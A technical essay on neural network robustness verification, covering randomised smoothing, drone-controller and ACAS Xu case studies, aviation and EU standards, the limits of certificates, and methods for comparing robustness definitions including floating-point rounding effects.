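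Even a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ is far from a worst-case guarantee. These images have 784 pixels, so a box half as wide as the ball in every direction fills only (1/2)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the ball's volume. The network would still pass if every image in that box were a counterexample.

### What randomised smoothing certifies

The word "probabilistic" also describes certificates that have a small chance of being wrong. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, calls a verification method probabilistic if it has at least a stated probability, such as 99.9%, of refusing to certify a non-robust input. The property being certified can still be a worst-case one. The best-known example is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues.

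Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network. For each input, it adds random noise many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each pixel. If the most frequent label has probability p, and p is above one half, the new classifier keeps that label at every Euclidean distance below

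σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels, a flat boundary. With p = 0.9, that boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the input. As the input moves straight toward it, the label's probability falls, reaching one half at the boundary. No other arrangement makes the probability fall faster.

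The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover an engineer who deploys the original network. Suppose a network with one input outputs A everywhere except in a narrow strip from 0.599 to 0.601, where it outputs B. At the input 0.59, its safe radius is 0.009. With σ = 0.1, only about 0.8% of the noisy copies land in the strip, so p is about 0.992 and the certified radius is about 0.24. The smoothed classifier outputs A throughout that radius, even though the original network outputs B in the strip.

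Because p is unknown, the method runs the network on a finite number of noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence, often 99.9%. At that level, about one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong. The formula also cannot certify an input if p is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a version that also uses the probability of the second most frequent label and can sometimes certify such inputs.

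Researchers often summarise these certificates by their average radius, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average can be badly misleading. It compares two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence. One always gives the same label, so it is wrong on half of the images. The other gives the correct label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

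| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant label | Average radius, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order of the two classifiers changes twice, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. Its label never varies, so more copies push the lower bound on p toward 1, and the radius grows without limit. The other classifier's radius can never exceed 1.28. At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's average radius is about 1.9.

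Sun and colleagues found the same bias in real training methods. On the hardest images, the methods with the best average radius on CIFAR-10 did worse than plain training with noise. The researchers then set a new record for average radius on CIFAR-10 with changes that included discarding hard images during training. They recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, from which a reader can calculate the share of images certified at any radius for a given σ.

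## Flight controllers, standards and the safety claims a verdict supports

Some networks output a command instead of choosing a class. Classification robustness (CR) and strong classification robustness (SCR) can't apply to these networks, which have no labels. Standard robustness (SR) and Lipschitz robustness (LR) still can, because they only limit how far the output moves.

Kessler and colleagues' gliding drone is an example. It is a few centimetres across, imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and steers by shifting its centre of mass, which tips the nose up or down. Its neural network controller receives the drone's position, pitch angle, two velocities and rate of rotation, and outputs where the centre of mass should be. The network has 11 hidden neurons and issues a command every half second to keep the drone on a straight path that descends at 45 degrees.

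The researchers trained an ordinary network to copy a conventional controller in nine simulated flights. They trained a second network for LR by penalizing the steepest change in output that an attack could find near each training point.

### A robustness check with very loose limits

Their query replaced LR with a looser condition, SR with δ = L/ε. Any counterexample to that condition also violates LR with the same L, but a "verified" verdict doesn't establish LR.

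They report results for 16 combinations of L and ε. In ten of these, L/ε is 1 or more. The data are apparently scaled from 0 to 1, so a limit this large permits almost any change, and both networks passed at every training point. The table shows the other six combinations.

| δ | ε | Ordinary training | Trained for LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
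| 0.1 | 0.01 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | timed out | 0% |

The ordinary network's first two results can't both be right if they cover the same points. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so with the same δ the pass rate can't rise from 96.1% to 98.5%. Perhaps timeouts removed different points from each row.

The failures in the first row are also odd. To move the output by more than 0.1 when no input moves by more than 0.0001, the network would need a slope above 1,000, which is hard to believe for 11 neurons trained on smooth flight data. The published query may explain this. It compares the output for the perturbed input with an output stored in the training data, although the text describes a comparison with the network's own output at the original point. If the stored output is the conventional controller's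 command, a perfectly steady network can fail because it copied that command inaccurately. (The query also limits the change in only one direction.)

### Four steering rules

The other four properties are steering rules. They apply to every combination of inputs within the range of the training data, and each involves a distance y* from the target path. An output of 0.187 separates commands that pitch the drone down from commands that pitch it up.

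| Rule | If the drone is | the output must be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least y* above the path | at least 0.187 (nose down) | passes from y* = 27 to 46, depending on the network |
| 2 | at least y* below the path | at most 0.187 (nose up) | passes from y* = 42 for every network |
| 3 | within y* of the path, at a middling pitch | between 0.184 and 0.19 | fails at every y* |
| 4 | up to y* above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly | at most 0.187 (nose up) | passes at every y* |

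The networks differ only on rule 1, where the ordinary network needs y* = 46 and the one trained for LR needs 30. Kessler and colleagues also tested networks that Flinkow's group had trained for individual rules. On rule 1, the one trained with DL2 needs 30 and the one trained with Gödel fuzzy logic needs 27. The study gives no example of two networks whose ranking reverses from one rule to another.

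These thresholds are very large. In the training data, the drone's horizontal position runs from 0.48 to 41.7, so a y* of 42 is longer than the whole flight. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed region is too wide to be useful.

The ordinary network may have passed rule 1 because there were no permitted inputs left to check. The height above the path is the vertical position plus the horizontal position. In a later test, the drone starts at a vertical position of at most 4.29. If the training flights started no higher, the greatest possible height above the path is 41.7 + 4.29 = 45.99, so no permitted input reaches 46. All four networks have the same result of 42 on rule 2, which suggests that no permitted inputs are left to check there either.

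Rule 4 looks suspicious for a similar reason, because it requires the nose to go up in some states where rule 1 requires it to go down. A network can satisfy both rules only if it outputs exactly 0.187 in those states or if none of them is within the permitted range. Kessler and colleagues describe rule 4 as behaviour that does not appear in the data, so there may be no such states.

A controller that always outputs 0.187 would pass all four rules at every y* and satisfy SR and LR for any limits, but it would never steer. The properties limit individual commands, and none requires the drone to approach its path.

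Kessler and colleagues used CORA, a tool that combines the network with the equations of flight and computes a region containing every position the drone could reach. They asked whether a drone starting at any height between 1.43 and 4.29 would be within 2 of the path after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the network trained for LR but not for the ordinary one. The computed region also includes positions the drone can't reach, so the failed proof doesn't show that the ordinary network would leave the drone farther than 2 from the path.

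A limit of 2 is much more useful than one of 27, but the proof covers only one starting speed, pitch and horizontal position. Wider ranges made the computed region grow out of control, and some runs took over eight hours even without wider ranges. Kessler and colleagues add that the successful network may have succeeded because it learned to control the drone better, rather than because it was robust.

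### Collision advice and its scores

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have both scores and labels. The five labels are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. In MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for users of the company's MATLAB software, a network is stable if small input changes cause only small output changes. It is robust if it is both stable and correct. The formulas for a region around x₀ are

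stability: if d(x, x₀) ≤ ε, then d(f(x), f(x₀)) ≤ δ
robustness: if d(x, x₀) ≤ ε, then d(f(x), y_true(x₀)) ≤ δ

where y_true(x₀) is the correct output at x₀. The first formula is SR. The second requires someone to know the correct output, and assumes that it is the same throughout the region.

MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* checks whether a network's advice in one encounter stays the same when the speeds of both aircraft may contain errors. In that encounter, the other aircraft is 15,000 feet away, directly to the left, and the network advises a weak right turn. The two aircraft fly at 954.6 and 1,050 feet per second.

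| Error in the speeds | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ±3% | default bounds | verified |
| ±8% | default bounds | unknown |
| ±8% | default bounds, region split in two | verified |
| ±8% | tighter bounds | verified |
| ±25% | tighter bounds, then an attack | falsified |

The three verdicts at ±8% concern the same property, region and network, so they differ only because of the verifier. The region changes at ±25%, and in the counterexample there, the other aircraft flies at only 802 feet per second and the network advises "clear of conflict". MathWorks considers this advice sensible because such a slow aircraft requires no manoeuvre. If MathWorks is right, the network fails CR on that input but would pass true-label robustness.

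### Covering the whole operating range

Five inputs are few enough to cover the whole operating range with boxes. MathWorks divides each input's range into 12 equal parts, which gives 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes, and checks whether the advice throughout each box matches the advice at its centre. The verifier proved this for 88,334 boxes, or 35.5%, in 16 seconds. The advice in all the proven boxes is "clear of conflict", so the check proved nothing about advice to turn.

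This is compatible with the verified right turn above because that single encounter had a fixed distance and two fixed angles, while each box in the grid spans about 5,000 feet of distance and 30 degrees in each angle.

The software reports no box as "violated" because of how it defines the word. It returns "violated" only if the whole box gets a different label from the expected one. Here the expected label is the network's own answer at the centre of the box, so this can never happen. Every box that contains a boundary between two kinds of advice therefore counts as "unproven", as does every box where the bounds were too loose. Dividing each input's range into twice as many parts would shrink the unproven share but produce 32 times as many boxes.

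The verifier calculated how far the scores could vary inside each box. The largest bound was about 205,590. MathWorks leaves the user to decide whether that is small enough, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the usual size of the scores.

This bound covers pairs of inputs in the same box, but global stability also concerns close inputs on opposite sides of a wall between boxes. The example is meant to cover those pairs by repeating the calculation on 31 more grids, each shifted by half a box in one or more directions, so that any two inputs less than half a box apart share a box in at least one grid. However, the published code shifts the grids by a whole box, so they line up with the original boxes and cover no new pairs. This would explain why the largest bound is identical in both runs.

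The first calculation is enough to repair the proof. If two inputs lie in boxes that touch, the boxes share a point. The scores differ by at most 205,590 between each input and that point, so they differ by at most 411,180 between the two inputs. This global bound is valid but twice as loose.

The method depends on having few inputs. Cutting each of 784 pixels into just two parts would give about 10²³⁶ boxes.

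### What the regulators and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, distinguishes stability from robustness in its guidance on machine learning, Issue 02 of which appeared in March 2024. It defines a stable model by a formula:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

Both inputs can vary, so this is global SR with δ and ε exchanged. The guidance does not fix δ, ε or the distance measure. If a developer may choose δ after seeing ε, every ReLU network passes, because its slope has a maximum. For the small network with a steepest slope of 4.1, inputs closer than 0.0024 always give outputs less than 0.01 apart. The formula therefore excludes no ReLU network until someone sets both limits based on the aircraft's requirements.

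Robustness has no formula in the guidance. It means that a system maintains its level of performance "under all foreseeable conditions", including rare combinations of conditions, inputs unlike the training data, and attacks. In EASA's vocabulary, a verified SR query is thus evidence of stability. (A draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation also uses "stability" for what most papers call local robustness.)

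The guidance sets separate objectives for these properties. A developer should verify that the trained model is stable over its whole operating range, for example against sensor noise, and robust in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. The developer should repeat both checks on the version that runs on the aircraft, since conversion can alter a network. Another objective concerns the stability of the training process, where the large differences that Le and Cao measured between random seeds would matter.

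EASA regards formal methods as promising evidence of robustness, but notes that in current research they seem "limited to local evaluations". The ACAS Xu grid goes beyond local evaluation for a network with five inputs, although it left almost two thirds of the range unproven. No comparable method exists for camera images, so meeting the objective of covering the whole range has to depend mainly on tests.

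The international standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines stability in words, as the extent to which the output "remains the same" when the inputs change. A developer who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must state a stability property. This property can either require the variation to stay below a threshold, as SR does, or measure the size of the stable region, as the safe radius does. The developer chooses the region and the threshold. The standard states that its set of properties is not exhaustive.

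ISO/IEC defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. But according to a note that follows, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its output when the input change is informative. This contradicts the definition, presumably by mistake, which is unfortunate in a document meant to settle terms.

Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. It contains no formula, distance or threshold for measuring robustness.

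| Text | What it fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, stability | a bound on output change for any two close inputs | distance measure and both limits |
| EASA, robustness | types of adverse condition to consider | property and measure of performance |
| ISO/IEC, stability | the kinds of question to ask | region, threshold and what counts as a change |
| AI Act, Article 15 | an appropriate level of robustness | everything else |

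The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases (EASA, 2026). In aviation, they have to work together with the sector's own safety rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that includes Article 15, and in September 2026 it still described them as proposed. Issue 03 of the guidance was also a proposal when EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, which may operate with nobody present to supervise.

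Leaving the numbers open is defensible, because the amount of error that is harmless differs between a drone's centre of mass and a collision score. But without those numbers, "stable according to EASA's definition" is incomplete, and two developers can both truthfully use it for guarantees of very different strength.

### From a verdict to a claim

Suppose a developer reports that the ACAS Xu network "is robust" because the query with ±3% speed error returned "verified". The proof supports this sentence:

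*If the other aircraft is exactly 15,000 feet away at the stated angles, and the two speeds are within 3% of 954.6 and 1,050 feet per second, this network's highest-scoring advice is a weak right turn.*

The sentence leaves out a great deal:

- Errors in distance and angle. The query fixes these inputs, so a distance of 15,001 feet is already outside the proof.
- Whether a weak right turn is the correct advice.
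- Every other encounter, and the other networks in the system, which take over when the previous advice or the vertical separation is different.
- Rounding and other differences between the network in the query and the software on the aircraft.
- What happens next, including whether the pilot turns in time and whether the aircraft then miss each other.

To claim that "speed errors will not cause wrong advice in this encounter", the developer needs further premises. The speed sensors must be accurate to within 3%, the other inputs must be exact, a weak right turn must be correct for every permitted pair of speeds, and the software on board must give the same answers as the verified network. A verifier can help with the premise about the other inputs if the developer widens the region to include errors in them. Sensor tests, aviation experts and software checks have to support the other premises.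 The premise about correct advice matters because the best advice apparently changes within the region of the ±25% query.

Other definitions need different premises.

| Verified property | Claim the proof supports | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CR at an input | no change within ε alters this label | that the label is correct throughout the ball |
| SR at an input | no change within ε moves the output by more than δ | that the original output is right and a shift of δ is harmless |
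| LR at an input | the output moves at most L times as far as the input | the same, with a harmless limit for each distance |
| Global robustness with abstention | two close inputs never get different labels unless the network abstains | that it abstains rarely and something safe happens when it does |
| A rule for a region | the network never gives a forbidden answer there | that the rule prevents the accident and the region includes every dangerous case |

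The rule in the last row comes closest to a safety claim because it specifies which answer is dangerous. "Never advise 'clear of conflict' when the other aircraft is this close" remains meaningful even if the scores change and the network switches from one turn to another. The drone's steering rules are also of this type, and they show that the type alone is not enough, because a rule is useful only if a controller that does nothing would violate it.

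A "falsified" verdict does not show whether the counterexample is dangerous or can occur in practice. An "unknown" verdict supports no safety claim, so it should count as neither a pass nor a failure.

### Certificates and the security they suggest

*Position*, by Andrew Cullen and three colleagues, argues that people are likely to read robustness certificates as much broader guarantees than they are. Papers call the certificates "guarantees" and "certified defences", and a company that believes the papers may decide it needs no other protection. Cullen and colleagues warn that the result could be "security theater", measures that look protective without protecting much.

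Their technical argument starts from the fact that a certified label may still be wrong. They add that a network can certify an input that an attacker has already altered. The certificate then guarantees that nearby inputs get the same wrong label, and the original may be the nearest input with a different label.

For example, an attacker of the classifier with its boundary at 0.6946 can change the input 0.7, which has label 1, to 0.68, which has label 0. The network can then correctly certify the new input for any radius below 0.0146.

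Cullen and colleagues accept that an attack can't change the label if the attacker can't move the input by more than the certified radius. Their statement that certificates provide no information about whether an attack has occurred might make this protection seem weaker than it is. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the received input has a certified radius of at least the attacker's limit, the original input had the same label. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 0.02, further than the radius of 0.0146. A system set to reject every input with a radius below the attacker's limit would have rejected the altered one. It still could not detect an ordinary mistake or an alteration that left the label unchanged.

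The assumed limit on how much an attacker can change an input is hard to justify. Rotating an image, for example, may change it far more, in pixel distance, than any certificate allows. The distance measure also matters, because reading a Euclidean radius as a per-pixel limit on a 784-pixel image overstates the protection by a factor of 28.

Certificates can also help an attacker, because they give a minimum distance to the nearest change of label, and the attacker can skip searching any closer than that. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This conflicts with returning a certificate to every user with each prediction.

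They also consider two objections. The first is that even partial protection improves security. They agree, but reply that the improvement may be lost if it makes users complacent. The second is that certificates are still meant for specialists, who know what the certificates don't cover. They reply that specialists pass results on to managers and customers who don't know this.

Both replies depend on how people interpret certificates, but Cullen and colleagues offer no measurements of this. They point to studies of how people understand privacy guarantees and call for similar work on robustness. Until someone does that work, we can only guess at the scale of the misunderstanding, though a developer can avoid adding to it by printing the region, distance measure and radius next to the word "certified".

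## How to compare definitions on one network

To tell whether changing the definition changed a verdict, one has to keep everything else the same, including the inputs, and rule out other explanations for any difference. The one-input network with classes A and B is a good test case because readers can work out its correct verdicts by hand. The four input values are 0.55, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5, and the settings are ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 0.05 and L = 1.

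### Fix everything except the definition

Every query should use the same network file, because retraining a network or converting it for other hardware can change the verdicts. An easy safeguard is to store a hash of the network file and the datasets, as the compiler in *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) does. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. If someone retrains the network after verification, the old proof no longer counts.

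The inputs also need fixed units. In Daggitt and colleagues' example, a network steers a car using sensor readings between −4 and 4 metres, rescaled to between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.1 in the query file therefore means 0.8 metres, whereas it would mean 0.1 metres for a network that takes unscaled readings.

Whoever runs the comparison should choose the inputs before seeing any verdicts. They should keep the inputs that the network misclassifies, but mark them, because their verdicts can depend on the reference answer.

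The time limit should apply to each definition at each input, not to each query. For ten classes, Vehicle splits CR into nine queries, one per rival label. SR needs twenty when split the same way, because each of the ten scores could rise too far or fall too far. A limit per query would therefore give SR more than twice as much time. Each query also takes time to start, which Kaulen and colleagues measured at between 0.9 seconds for the tool nnenum and 14.2 seconds for NNV. Starting NNV twenty times would take 284 seconds, nearly all of a five-minute limit. Le and Cao chose five minutes because α,β-CROWN had solved few more queries after that point in the 2025 competition.

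Results also depend on the verifier's version. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues ran yearly versions of ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, on 912 checks of neural network code. The 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, the 2025 version gave 231 correct and ten wrong, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong.

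### Write out the formulas and what they imply

It helps to write each definition as a formula and list its five choices: the inputs, the region, the reference answer, the aspect of the answer it checks, and whether it must hold on all or most of the region. A changed verdict is much easier to explain if only one choice differs. On the small network, CR and SR differ only in the aspect they check, which is the label for CR and the scores for SR. In the published formulas of Casadio and colleagues, they also differ in the reference answer, so a disagreement has two possible causes.

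Then work out which pairs of verdicts are impossible.

| If this is true | this can't be false |
|---|---|
| LR(ε, L) | SR(ε, εL) |
| SCR(ε, η), if η is at least 0.5 and the scores are probabilities | CR(ε) for the same class |
| SR(ε, δ), if the margin at the input is above 2δ | CR(ε) |
| any of these definitions at ε | the same definition at a smaller ε |

If a verifier returns "verified" for the left-hand side and "falsified" for the right-hand side, a formula, a file or the tool contains a mistake. Running the network on the counterexample usually shows which verdict is wrong. If the counterexample is genuine, the "verified" verdict is wrong. Kaulen and colleagues settle disagreements between tools in this way. They require a counterexample from any tool that reports a violation, and they recompute the outputs from the input instead of using the ones the tool lists.

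The last row would have caught the drone controller's pass rate rising when the ball grew.

The implications between definitions also make some verification runs unnecessary. For example, the small network's margin at the input 1.5 is 0.92, so if SR holds there with δ = 0.05, CR must hold too.

### Match the parameters

At the edge of the ball, LR allows the output to change by up to εL, so a fair comparison uses SR with δ = εL. Casadio and colleagues used a δ ten times εL. The small network's settings don't match either, since εL is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Setting L to 0.5 makes the two equal and leaves all four LR verdicts unchanged.

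For SCR, η should stay above 0.5 and apply to probabilities. If the verifier can't handle a softmax, two conditions on the raw scores can often determine whether SCR holds. With ten classes and η = 0.52, SCR holds if the true class leads every other class by more than 2.28 throughout the ball. It fails if some input in the ball reduces the lead over any class to 0.08 or less. (These thresholds are ln(9 × 0.52/0.48) and ln(0.52/0.48), rounded.) Both conditions are linear, so ordinary verifiers can check them. If the smallest lead is between the two thresholds, SCR may or may not hold.

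Radii measured with different distances also need converting. With n input values, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√n, which is 28ε for a 784-pixel image. A proof for the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3 therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3/28, or about 0.0107. A proof for an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε covers only the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. A counterexample found in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is also a counterexample for the ℓ2 ball of radius 28ε, because the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ ball.

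Comparing certifiers with a converted radius can show that the one with the larger region is stronger, but not that the one with the smaller region is. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares an ℓ2 certifier with ERAN, which uses ℓ∞, after shrinking ERAN's radius by this rule. Ignoring rounding, ERAN certifies and correctly classifies 97.1% of MNIST images and the ℓ2 certifier 95.4%, but ERAN's lead might come entirely from its smaller region. On Fashion-MNIST, ERAN reaches only 49.4% and the ℓ2 certifier 79.5%. The ℓ2 certifier is clearly stronger here because it certifies more images over a larger region.

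### Compare the verdicts input by input

A comparison should count "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" verdicts separately. For example, a verifier might verify 60 of 100 images, falsify 30 and leave 10 unknown for CR, but verify 50, falsify 10 and leave 40 unknown for SR. CR would then hold for 60 to 70 images and SR for 50 to 90, so either could hold more often, even though CR has the higher verified share.

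Two definitions can also have the same pass rate but give different results on individual inputs. On the small network, CR and SR each pass three of the four inputs, but they agree on only two.

| | SR holds | SR fails |
|---|---|---|
| **CR holds** | 0.7 and 1.5 | 1.0 |
| **CR fails** | 0.55 | none |

With a real verifier this table would have three rows and three columns, to make room for "unknown".

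In a large sample, the inputs on which the definitions disagree also show whether a difference in pass rates could be due to chance. If 20 of 200 images pass only CR and 8 pass only SR, the difference is 12 images, with a standard error of about √(20 + 8), or 5.3. The difference is more than twice the standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. A claim about a training method also requires results from networks trained with several random seeds.

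The next step is to test each counterexample against the other definitions, which takes one run of the network. At 0.55, the CR counterexample x = 0.45 changes the label but moves the score by only 0.01, so SR allows it. At 1.0, the SR counterexample x = 1.1 moves the score by 0.41 without changing the label, so CR allows it.

A counterexample to one definition sometimes violates another too, which settles the second query without a run. For example, the input 1.1 also violates LR. If the counterexample doesn't violate the other definition, we still don't know whether that definition holds. At the same centre, a verifier could refute LR with x = 1.005, where the score has moved by only 0.02. This is within δ, so the input doesn't violate SR, even though SR fails elsewhere in the ball.

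### Vary the parameters

The value at which the verdict changes is more informative than a verdict at one setting, because it shows how close the network came to the opposite verdict. The table gives these values for the small network. The last three columns use ε = 0.1.

| Input | Safe radius | Lowest score for A | Smallest δ for SR | Smallest L for LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
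| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 4 |

Raising L from 1 to 5 increases the number of inputs that pass LR from two to four. If δ is set to εL, which is then 0.5, every input also passes SR, so the disagreement between LR and SR at 1.5 depends on the parameters. With δ equal to εL, the two definitions disagree only if L is at least 0.2 and below 4.

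The disagreement between CR and SR has a different cause, which is the logic of the definitions. To match CR, SR would have to fail at 0.55 and hold at 0.7. But SR needs the same δ of 0.01 to hold at either input, so it disagrees with CR on at least one of them whatever δ one chooses.

How much the definitions disagree also depends on ε. With δ still at 0.05, CR and SR both hold at all four inputs when ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.3 they agree only at the input 1.5. Someone who tested only ε = 0.01 might conclude that the definitions are interchangeable.

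### Time-outs, loose bounds and clamped scores

If one definition produces harder queries than another, time-outs can make the network look less robust under it. Troxell and colleagues compared verifiers on networks that they knew to be robust. In one set, the ReLUs come in pairs, and at least one ReLU in each pair is always active. Verifiers that treat each ReLU separately don't account for this. PyRAT verified all 14 of these instances, α,β-CROWN 13 and Marabou two. On another set, with radii chosen from the networks' exact safe radii, NeuralSAT verified 27 of 31 instances and PyRAT 19. Rerunning unresolved queries with a second verifier or a much longer time limit can therefore show whether time-outs caused a difference in measured robustness between definitions.

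Troxell and colleagues also propose a measure of how loose a verifier's crude bounds are. This gap is the smallest margin found by sampling minus the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the smallest sampled margin. For the two-pixel network with ε = 0.1, the true smallest margin is 0.1 and interval arithmetic gives −0.1, so the gap is 2. In a standard MNIST benchmark, the last 16 instances had gaps of at least 200,000. When a verifier returns "unknown" for an instance with a sampled margin well above zero and a very large gap, the cause is probably loose bounds rather than a fragile network.

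Even a fast method with no time-outs can leave many inputs undecided. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 certifier proves robustness for 46.1% of test images and attacks refute it for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, which Murray attributes to a loose Lipschitz bound.

Replacing the softmax with a clamp, as Casadio and colleagues did, can affect CR and SR in opposite ways. Suppose the raw scores for two classes are 130 and 110. A clamp at 100 makes them equal, so a CR query that requires one class to score strictly higher fails, even though the original network clearly favors the first class. The clamp also removes score changes above 100, which makes SR easier to pass, so it's worth counting how often the scores reach the limit.

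A verifier bug can also affect one definition more than another. A counterexample to CR must satisfy an "or" condition, that some other class scores at least as high as the expected one, while a counterexample to SCR must satisfy only a single inequality. Troxell and colleagues found that a popular verifier mishandled "or" conditions and returned "verified" for networks that were not robust. Until the developers fixed this, a comparison of CR with SCR could have shown a difference caused only by the bug.

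The small network is a useful control. Its safe radius at 0.55 is 0.05, so a working verifier should return "verified" for CR at ε = 0.04 and "falsified" at ε = 0.06. Values of ε much closer to 0.05 are a poor test, because several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples when Troxell and colleagues set ε to 99.9% of the exact safe radius.

### Rounding

Deployed networks often compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

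LR is especially sensitive to rounding errors because it divides by the input distance, which can be tiny. In 32-bit arithmetic, the small network's inputs and scores near 0.7 are both spaced about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The true slope is 0.1, so the computed score stays the same for about ten input steps and then jumps by one step. The nearest jump is at most about five input steps away, so the ratio of output change to input change there is at least about 0.2. LR with L = 0.15 therefore fails in 32-bit arithmetic even though it holds in exact arithmetic, while SR with δ = 0.05 isn't affected.

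It is harder to say how often rounding changes real verdicts. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C on programs whose correct verdicts they knew in advance. About 3% of all runs ended in a wrong verdict, but most runs reached no conclusion. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong.

The study didn't test neural network verifiers, so these figures don't measure their error rate. Two of the eight tools, CBMC and Pinaka, produced 203 of the 225 wrong verdicts, and all 203 were false alarms. On programs that call the standard mathematical library, supplying explicit code for its functions removed almost all of these two tools' errors, so much of the problem was missing information about the functions rather than rounding.

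Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verification competition into C and replayed the known counterexamples. For two of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples still violated the property.

Kaulen and colleagues met the same problem in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated the property on the machine where they were found but not on the machine where they were checked. The organisers scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. On the main track, the tolerance raised the number of results counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample from 62 to 495, because each newly accepted counterexample contradicted every tool that had returned "verified". SobolBox accounted for 382 of the 433 additional cases, and α,β-CROWN had no such results under either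 rule. The tolerance also swapped the fifth- and sixth-placed tools.

Murray tested whether rounding could produce counterexamples to certificates based on a Lipschitz bound. These bounds are usually conservative, which might leave enough room for rounding errors. The certifier used exact fractions, and other researchers had formally verified it. Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of three 32-bit networks, all at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the certified test images at the normal radii found none.

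The result changed when Murray deliberately added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a large number to small ones causes rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were false. On CIFAR-10, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. Rounding thus seems a minor concern for an ordinary network at an ordinary radius, but it is a serious one if the network comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier.

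Murray's new certifier allows for the largest possible rounding error, which lowers the certified share on CIFAR-10 from 46.1% to 18.9% for the same network, definition and radius. On MNIST, the share falls only from 95.7% to 95.5%. Comparing CR from one certifier with SR from the other could therefore produce a 27-point gap on CIFAR-10 that is unrelated to the definitions.

In practice, replay every counterexample in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If it works in only one, count it separately as a numerical case.

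### Writing the queries in Vehicle and VNN-LIB

A specification language makes it easier to change one choice at a time. In the Vehicle tutorial, the ball and the condition on the output are separate definitions, so one can replace the second and leave the first alone. For a perturbed image x, the three conditions could look like this:

```
CR    forall j . j != y => classifier x ! y > classifier x ! j
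SCR   classifier x ! y > eta
SR    forall j . -delta <= classifier x ! j - centre ! j <= delta
```

Here `classifier x ! j` is the score of class j, and y is the expected class. The tutorial's main property uses `foreach`, so Vehicle returns a separate verdict for each image, as the input-by-input table requires. With `forall`, it would return one verdict for the whole dataset. The user supplies ε on the command line, so a short script can repeat the comparison at many radii.

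According to the tutorial, Marabou accepts only one use of the network per specification, but SR needs the scores at both the perturbed image and the centre. One workaround is to compute the centre's scores beforehand and supply them as data, as `centre` does above. These must be the network's own scores, not the dataset's labels.

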